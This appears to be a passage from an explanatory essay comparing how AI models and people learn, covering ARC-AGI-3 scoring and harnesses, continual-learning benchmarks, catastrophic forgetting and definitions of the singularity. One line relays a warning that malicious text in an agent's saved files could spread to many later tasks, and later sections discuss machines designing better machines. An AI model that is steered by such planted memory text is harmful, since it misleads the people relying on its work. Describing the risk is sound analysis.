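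This reply may explain the gap, but it doesn't narrow it. A child who needs fewer words because she asks about the ones she doesn't know is still a more efficient learner. Researchers have also found it hard to give models the same advantage. The winning model in BabyLM's interaction track wrote stories and learned from the grades a larger model gave them. It scored 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the best models trained without interaction.

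The last reply is that children get a head start from evolution. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says humans are "intelligent from the start". Counting evolution as experience would change the question, because nobody knows how to measure it in words of text.

Frank's results somewhat limit what a head start can explain. Children need thousands of examples to learn their first words and only a few for later ones, so they aren't fast word learners from birth. Genes may still explain part of the improvement, since they guide how the brain matures. But children also use the words they already know to work out new ones, so part of their speed is learned.

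## Compare learning of an unfamiliar task from a few attempts

A language model that has finished training can use everything it knows on a new task, as an adult can. If we count only what the model and the person see from the start of the task, we leave out the model's trillions of words of training, and the comparison gives a very different result. In the tests below, the model's weights stay fixed, so any learning takes place in its context.

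### A grammar book and a simulated world

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any text online, so a language model can't learn much of it in training. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave several models a word list, some translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, then asked them to translate new sentences. For comparison, one person learned the language from the same sources. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one.

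| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google put the whole book into the input of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, and a rater marked the translations from 0 to 6. The model nearly matched the person when translating into Kalamang (about 5.5 to 5.6) but was well behind when translating into English (4.1 to 5.5). These marks are a rough guide, because the rater, who was also the human learner, was not fluent in Kalamang and could recognise their own translations. The comparison also included only one person, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit models got from the book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

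The other early case is AdA, an agent that DeepMind presented in 2023. It acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where hidden rules determine what happens when two objects touch. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on a huge range of automatically generated tasks, fixed its weights, and then let it try each new task several times. On hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as people did, but this quick learning came after billions of steps of practice in the same world.

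People kept their lead on unfamiliar tasks for longer against general-purpose models. In a 2025 study by Archana Warrier and colleagues, 517 people did better than three frontier models on tests of what they had understood after exploring 43 small grid worlds. One test asked them to predict hidden parts of the picture.

### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games made by ARC Prize's own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player is told only that this is a game and the goal is to win, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

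In a game code-named cd82, for example, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the player must recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player may pass it by luck, while later ones combine rules from earlier levels.

The designers tried to keep prior knowledge from helping much. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on the sort of knowledge that Core Knowledge theory attributes to babies. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need.

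Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and made them harder than the public ones, with mostly different rules. It tests companies' models on 55 of these, called the semi-private set, and saves the other 55 for a competition.

### How the people did

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games, with one attempt at each. Staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

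ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games this way and considered only those that at least two people had finished. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game succeeded, not that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished bp35.

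The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If four people completed it, ARC Prize uses the third-lowest count. Players who got stuck on a level don't affect its baseline, so the baseline for a late level comes from players good enough to get that far. "The median tested person" is therefore a somewhat better player than the median of everyone tested.

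In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline. It also raised the most a model can score on a level from 100% to 115%, so quick play on most levels can make up for slow play on another. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### How the score works

A model's score for a level is

level score = (median person's actions / model's actions)²

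If the median person needs 10 actions, the formula gives these results:

| Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

ARC Prize squares the ratio so that a model can't get a respectable score by trying actions at random until something works. In official tests, it also stops a model after five times the human number of actions, to save money. A model that needed 100 actions would score 0% in practice, because its run would end at 50.

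Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a model plays such a game like this:

| Level | Weight | Median person's actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% |

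Its score for the game is 4.75 out of 15, or 32%, although it finished four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Models that play very differently can get the same total score. A model would score 62.7% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the median person, or if it matched that person on some games and failed the others. The score for each game is also capped at 100%, so a model that only matches the median person on every game gets the same total as one that needs half as many actions. We therefore need the action counts themselves to tell whether a model learns faster than people.

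### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The best models scored below 1% when ARC Prize released the games in March 2026. The table shows how quickly top scores rose on the semi-private set.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
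| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple set-up. Between moves, the model keeps the notes it wrote down but loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long.

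OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

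OpenAI obviously benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize found a large effect as well when it ran GPT-6 Astra both ways:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

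The model did well at every reasoning setting when its reasoning was kept. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, the model did better with reasoning off than on the low setting. This may be because it then did more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps.

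The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing models with people. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking, whereas playing in the Standard harness is a bit like having a new player take over after every move with only the previous player's notes.

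Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. A widely repeated comparison of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which also appeared in TNW's early coverage, makes the improvement look larger than it was. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

Some of the ability may have existed before September. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims a score of 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. These results deserve less trust than ARC Prize's because outsiders can usually test only on the public games, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all of those by replaying human moves.

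A harness can also contain help for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one after working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, manages the model's memory without supplying strategies for the games.

The latest result is from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize confirmed the score, but doesn't specify the harness. If the model used the Provider Adapter, the score improved by a tenth of a point. A score of 100% in the Standard harness would be much more interesting, because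 it would close a gap of 37 points.

### What the models learned during a game

ARC Prize can replay each game next to the model's reasoning, which often shows whether the model understood the rules or got lucky. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on ARC Prize staff's review of 160 replays from two earlier models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

These models noticed what individual moves did but rarely combined these observations. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished all of it.

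The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as if it were Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Knowledge from training slowed learning in such cases.

Sometimes a model won a level without learning the game. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and the model never recovered from its mistake. A single win can be a coincidence, so it is better to test learning over several levels.

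GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, which resembled computer code. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it listed the cells to click for each operation and planned sequences such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game, it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

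In a separate test, ARC Prize let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened. The human players didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a test of the model and its tools together. The results below come from runs without the tools.

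At the maximum reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, but articles often report them next to the 99.9% score.

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they became able to finish the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, and given this finding, it probably lost points mostly because it failed to understand some games, and less because it used extra actions in games it did understand.

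### What ARC Prize concluded

ARC Prize concluded that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed people on ARC Prize's own measure of action efficiency. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments, in a statement that Live Science quotes from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

ARC Prize did not conclude that the model was AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with François Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and results on 55 grid games can't establish that. Its post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes the games as narrow in scope, with fixed rules and definite goals.

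ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* drew a broader conclusion in its headline, that the model had surpassed people in the ability to take on the unknown, although the article explained the two harnesses and the limits of the games. Whether the result supports a claim like "AI learns faster than people" depends on what the action counts leave out.

### Thinking between moves is free

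The score ignores the cost of reasoning between moves, and counting money instead of moves reverses the result. ARC Prize paid $17,332 for GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum reasoning, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. It paid its human players about $12.78 per game they attempted. If they finished 42% of games, as people did on the public set, and got a $5 bonus for each one they finished, a finished game cost about $35. GPT-6 Astra was about nine times as expensive, though the gap would be smaller if people finished fewer of the harder private games.

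ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity costs 0.067 cents a game. The model's price is almost half a million times as high, but the comparison is unfair because that price also covers OpenAI's chips, buildings and staff, while the human figure covers only the brain's energy.

None of this refutes the claim that the model needed less experience. Thinking for longer gives a player no new information about a game, so a player who works out the rules from 20 moves has learned from less than one who needs 40, whatever the thinking cost. ARC Prize chose to count actions because it wanted to measure how well a player turns information into a strategy. The cost does refute the claim that AI learns these games more cheaply than people.

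### Were the people trying to save moves?

ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games but gave no bonus for finishing them in few moves. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking it through. Some of their extra moves may therefore reflect haste rather than slow learning. Neither the testers nor the models were told how ARC Prize would score them, but the models were under much less time pressure.

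This could explain part of the 51.7% difference. A simple check would be to repeat the test with plenty of time and a bonus for using few moves. If people then needed only half as many moves, GPT-6 Astra's lead would disappear. The effect may be smaller than that, because some testers restarted levels to improve their play without being paid to.

Other features of the test favour the people. ARC Prize selected games that people could finish, and discarded or changed the others. It also excluded people who made little effort, and left everyone who failed a level out of that level's baseline. GPT-6 Astra's lead is larger when it is compared with the average tester. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than that in July, with 38.3% in OpenAI's set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored more, with 62.7%, despite playing the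 harder private games with a less favourable harness. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but it is plausible given that people finished 42% of attempts.

The result also doesn't show whether the model beats the best players. The median player in a group of ordinary people is a reasonable standard for "faster than a typical person", but "faster than any person" would require comparing the model with the fastest player on each level.

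### Could the model have practised?

A player who has already seen a hundred similar games will learn the next one more quickly. ARC Prize thinks AI models had this advantage on its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct number for each colour in those puzzles without being told the code, which suggests that its training included a lot of material about them. A company can also have a model repeatedly invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts.

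ARC Prize showed the first ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra came out, so companies had time to train their models on similar games. Outsiders can't tell from the score whether OpenAI did. Memorising games doesn't help a model with private games that have different rules, but having practised on thousands of other grid games with hidden rules might still help.

The testers had practised too, since many adults have played video games for years. If practice makes someone better at learning games that really are new, their learning has improved. But doing better on new games doesn't show how far that improvement extends. AdA learned new tasks at human speed within the world where it had trained, which gave no reason to think it could learn a language such as Kalamang.

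Testing this requires tasks that the model's developers could not have anticipated. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model had probably read a great deal about the original. The result is better evidence that the model can apply old knowledge than that it can learn something entirely new from a few attempts.

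### Small games with exact rules

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. If pressing a key rotates an object once, the player can usually rely on that key to rotate it again. The model also receives each picture as text, with the exact colour of all 4,096 cells, so it doesn't have to interpret a blurred or incomplete view.

Experience outside such games is often less conclusive. Suppose half of all diseased plants recover without treatment, and a gardener wants to know whether a new spray raises this to 60%. The gardener would need to spray about 200 plants to detect that difference reliably, and being cleverer wouldn't reduce the number to five. On a task like this, the ability to draw every logical consequence from one observation helps much less.

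The games' exact rules don't make the comparison within the games unfair, because the people played by the same rules. But they limit what we can infer from the comparison about other work, such as learning to manage a team or calm an angry customer, where the goal is unclear and the same action can have different effects on different days.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a perfect score can be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. TecStudio reports that users complained that the model stopped during long jobs to ask strange questions and repeated the same steps. It also scored 53 on an index of programming tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra.

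## Check whether what is learned is kept

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of new games within a few moves, but playing them didn't change its weights. If it played one of those games again a month later without its notes, it would have to start over. One of ARC Prize's human testers would probably remember at least how the controls worked.

People keep getting better at a job for months because they remember what they learn and build on it. A new clerk in an accounts department spends her first week learning the software. By the second month she knows which suppliers send wrong invoices, and by the sixth she notices an odd invoice before she has finished reading it. She could hardly have learned to spot a supplier's mistakes while she was still learning to use the software.

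A model with fixed weights starts every session with the skills it had when its training ended. Bostrom makes this point in The Week with his remark about a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney make the stronger claim that models can't learn while running.

Both descriptions are right about the weights, but an agent that reads yesterday's notes isn't quite on its first day. It is more like a recruit who loses her memory every night but has a handover file to read each morning. The agent's performance depends on what is in the notes and how well it uses them.

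### Four ways to carry learning forward

| Method | What stays | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | The full record of earlier work | The model reads a growing record again and again | The record gets too long, or recent cases crowd out older ones |
| Notes and retrieval | Summaries or selected past cases | Writing, storing and searching the notes | A note leaves out the reason for a decision, or the search misses it |
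| Periodic retraining | Whatever the new training puts into the weights | New data, chips and fresh safety tests | Users wait for the next version, and old skills may suffer |
| Weight changes in use | Lessons from current work | Training during the job, and separate weights to store and check | A mistake becomes part of the model |

The first method is the simplest. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. On the last job it reads about 200,000 tokens, and over all 100 jobs it reads about 10 million, compared with 200,000 if it had kept nothing. Companies often charge less for text that a model has recently read, which lowers the bill but leaves the input the same length.

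Notes are much shorter, but they can leave out what matters. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) complains that after he and Claude Code had worked hard to find an improvement, Claude Code often reversed it because its summary of the session didn't explain why they had made it. He compares learning from notes to a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt and the next student reads the teacher's notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, but the comparison is a bit harsh because office work is usually easier to describe in writing than saxophone playing.

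Retraining puts new knowledge into the weights, where it takes up no space in the input. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one model writes articles and questions about new events and another trains on them. The researchers used invented events set in 2030 to 2035, so the answers could not already be in any model's training data. A Gemma 3 model trained this way answered 79% of the questions correctly, against 54% for an alternative method. But the updated models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking these up in a database worked better.

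Some companies want to retrain models much more often. Trajectory, a start-up described by Inc. Russia, collects feedback from a customer's work and automatically retrains an open model on it. Its founders compare ordinary models to very clever graduate students in their first job, much as Bostrom does. The claim that its customers' models keep getting better comes from the company itself.

Letting a model change its own weights is the least mature of the four methods. The Rio Times reports that the self-editing model with 27 billion weights undid its edit in five of eight sessions. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves.

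### How new training erases an old skill

Unlike adding a note, changing the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting. Researchers demonstrated this in 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), and a model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. The model calculates what tip to leave in a restaurant:

tip = (first weight + second weight × abroad) × bill

Here "abroad" is 1 in a foreign country and 0 at home. People at home tip 20%, so training on home bills sets the first weight at 0.20 and leaves the second at 0. The model then trains only on foreign bills, where people tip 5%. At first it calculates tips that are too high. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers both by the same amount until they add up to 0.05. The first weight ends at 0.125 and the second at −0.075. The model now calculates the correct tip abroad, but at home it calculates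 12.5% instead of 20%.

Weights of 0.20 and −0.15 would have been right in both places. Training missed them because no foreign bill showed that the home tips were going wrong. If we mix some home bills into the new training, which researchers call replay, the model gets both right. Replay needs the old data, which people who adapt someone else's model often don't have. The method in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) avoids that need by having the model generate the replay examples.

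Even language models with billions of weights can lose old skills when trained on new tasks. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) trained two models on a series of tasks. The models' specialist knowledge improved, but their reasoning and reading comprehension got worse.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the weights that turn a model's calculations into a probability for each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in tokens that rarely appear in the new text. This makes sense because each training step raises the probability of the actual next token and lowers the others, so the probability of a token that never appears is only pushed down.

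A small change to the training method reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in the seven settings where training was stable, without harming new learning. Combining it with replay reduced forgetting by about 80% in one test. Repairing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent this damage during training.

Google's "sleep" method, mentioned earlier, is designed to avoid overwriting altogether. According to Search Engine Journal, new knowledge goes into weights the model wasn't using before, and the model then trains on examples it generates by mixing knowledge from different fields. When a model using this method learned to translate one new language after another, it got hardly any worse at the earlier ones, while ordinary training and learning from the input both led to forgetting.

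### How much do agents gain from experience?

A system that forgets nothing may still fail to get better at its job. To find out whether experience helps, we have to run the same system with and without it, because a strong model may do well on the tenth task simply because it would do well on any task. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure the difference like this:

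gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, its gain is 25%, because the 15 extra points are a quarter of the 60 it was missing.

In one of the benchmark's six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

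| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| One long Claude Code session, with older parts condensed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Facts that a tool called Mem0 stores and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
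| A playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat most of them, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched it at the same cost. The tasks also have only tens of cases each, which favours the full record, because a record of months of work would no longer fit in the model's context.

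The agents clearly learned in sales forecasting and in mapping radio channels, but hardly at all in a task about disease studies, where correlations seem to have misled them. They often stuck to an early belief even after feedback showed it was wrong. When given the full record, GPT-5.4 learned within each phase of a task but carried over almost nothing when conditions changed.

The small model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment had a similar gain by the same formula. It gained 29% from records of past attempts, and adding weight changes raised this to 32%.

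A November experiment shows that the timing of the measurement also matters. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with half an hour for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. The table shows the lead of the copy with memory, in points out of 100.

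| Agent's model | Average lead during the half hour | Difference in the final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Across the five agents, the best solution found with memory was 24.0 points ahead of the best found without it after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points ahead at the deadline. Memory mostly helped the agents start faster. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a first working solution about nine minutes sooner with it. After that, the copies with memory improved their solutions no more than the copies without it, although a better first solution leaves less to improve.

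Old lessons sometimes did harm, as when very specific notes led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. In the same test, notes from an unrelated series of problems improved two agents' final results about as much as relevant notes did, so part of the benefit may have come from general working habits. Most comparisons were run only once, and even the longest series gave an agent just two and a half hours of work, so we can learn little from them about months on a job.

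The assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to ordinary work. It has 120 jobs from 89 professional roles, and each job has five assignments that build on one another. In one job, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that affect the team's processor, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapt a fix, check security and write notices for customers. The best of 17 systems, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.67% of the assignments, with one chance to revise each assignment after feedback.

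That figure mostly measures how well a model does the job, rather than how much it learns on the job. One unmet requirement fails an assignment, and a second failure ends the job and counts every later assignment as failed too. Claude Opus 5 passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or 76%. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that isolating learning would require a second run that wipes the memory before each job. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison by having agents do 100 tasks in each of five fields, both in sequence and independently.

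The rankings in these experiments include only AI systems. Experts checked that the tasks in Continual Learning Bench were learnable, but we can't tell from that whether a person would gain 25% or 90% from the same cases.

### Is this the main thing AI lacks?

Patel thinks it is. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do editing work for his podcast, and rated them 5 out of 10. The score bothered him less than the models' failure to improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing many small things. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a person would.

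Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in a 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that language models are the wrong starting point because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He said a system that learned continually wouldn't need a separate training phase.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, disagrees with Patel. Patel quotes him as saying that data on white-collar tasks is so easy to collect that AI should take over those tasks within five years, even if progress stalls. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a model can't learn a job at work, because a company can teach it the job in advance. The blogger thezvi is also less worried than Patel. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says that once he has figured out how to make AI do something, "it's done".

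The disagreement is largely about how much of a job is the same everywhere. Tax rules apply to thousands of firms, so a developer can train a model on them once. But only one firm knows that its biggest client hates phone calls, and the client's preference may change next year.

AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. The first claim seems too strong. A company that expects models to learn without the practice in two years might still pay for it because the practice makes money now.

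In the 2026 experiments, memory measurably helped agents with local facts, so Patel's 2025 claim that users were stuck with the abilities a model came with is now too strong. But the best system in Asawa and colleagues' test achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Some of the rest may be out of reach for people too.

### What one copy learns, the others can use

A model's learning has one big advantage over a person's. As Bostrom wrote in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), each new copy of a machine intelligence can start with everything its predecessors learned.

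Copying can make even a slow learner cheap to train, as the earlier example of 1,000 workers showed. The copies could also practise at the same time and pool the results, so learning would take less time. Patel thinks a model able to do this across every job in the economy might become superintelligent quite quickly, without further advances in methods. By December 2025 he also expected diminishing returns, because the millionth copy of a consultant is unlikely to see anything important that the others have missed.

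Copies of an AI can already share notes easily, because they can all read the same file. Combining what thousands of copies have learned is harder, because some of it is confidential and some lessons contradict others. Sharing can also spread a mistake to many copies at once, which rarely happens among human employees. Qin and colleagues warn that one wrong assumption in an agent's saved files, or a piece of malicious text, could affect many later tasks.

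### Give both the same job for a month

The best way to test whether a system learns a particular job from less experience than people do is to start both on it the same day. The job, such as handling refunds at an invented company, should depend on local rules that nobody could have learned beforehand. The people and the system each get 20 new cases a day for 20 working days, receive the same feedback, and may keep notes. A second copy of the system does the same cases but loses its memory every night.

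One worker's score on 20 cases can easily be off by 9 points through luck. With 20 people and 20 runs of each version of the system, the error in each daily average falls to about 2 points. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Share of cases handled correctly | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New employees | 50% | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| System with memory | 78% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
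| Same system, wiped every night | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The system is better at the job for the first two weeks, but the employees learn more. They close 76% of the gap between their first-day score and a perfect score, while memory closes 32% of the system's gap. A test stopped on day 5 would show only that the system was well ahead. If the employees are still improving on day 20, the test should continue, since Patel's comparison with a video editor allows six months.

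The company should change one of its refund rules on day 11 to see who adapts and who keeps applying the old one. The model's version has to stay the same throughout, or an update could look like learning on the job. To test whether frequent retraining is enough, the researchers can add another group of runs with the developer retraining the model every week. They should give that model the same general tests before and after the month to check for forgetting.

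On day 21, a new copy of the system gets the saved notes or weights and starts work alongside a newly hired person, who gets the employees' notes. If the copy scores 85% on its first morning, the system has passed on everything it learned. The new employee will probably need at least part of another month to learn the job.

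## Match a singularity claim to a definition that can be tested

A system could learn a clerk's job faster than any person and still not speed up AI research. A claim that the singularity has begun therefore needs separate evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on how the speaker defines the singularity.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separates three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, technology changes faster and faster, with unpredictable results. In the core sense, machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Change could keep speeding up without machines designing their successors, and even if they did so for a long time, speed and intelligence might not approach infinity.

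### Good: a machine that designs better machines

The core sense comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine before 2000.

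To confirm that Good's intelligence explosion had started, we would have to see a machine beat the best people at all intellectual work, not just a few tasks, and then design a better machine.

Anthropic has reported results of that narrower kind. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Claude Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times as fast in one internal test, compared with about 4 times for a skilled person. In a separate experiment on a safety research problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic added that its models still lag well behind in choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

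### Vinge: the end of prediction

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" popular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Greater-than-human intelligence would be the cause, and Vinge thought it could come from computers, networks, links between computers and brains, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

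On this definition, we should see forecasts fail because something more intelligent than people has taken over making progress. We can test the first part, whether forecasts fail. Suppose forecasters give 90% ranges for 100 measures of technology a year ahead. If they are well calibrated, about 90 results will fall inside the ranges. If only 50 do, and the forecasters keep missing after they widen their ranges, their models have stopped working. Overconfident forecasters miss often in ordinary times too, so we would need to compare the result with earlier years.

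At least one forecast has held up so far, since GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was close to Epoch AI's trend line. One success over about three months is a small sample, but Vinge described the opposite.

Vinge also listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Machines would take over more and more skilled jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He thought ideas that once took decades to spread were taking about eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination. These symptoms are poor tests because they would also appear if AI improved steadily and never passed human intelligence. He was more specific about what would happen if no singularity was coming. Hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it.

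Other descriptions of the threshold are harder to test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares it to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing anything. If crossing the threshold is unnoticeable, observations made at the time can't confirm or refute a claim that we crossed it last week.

### Kurzweil: ever-faster change

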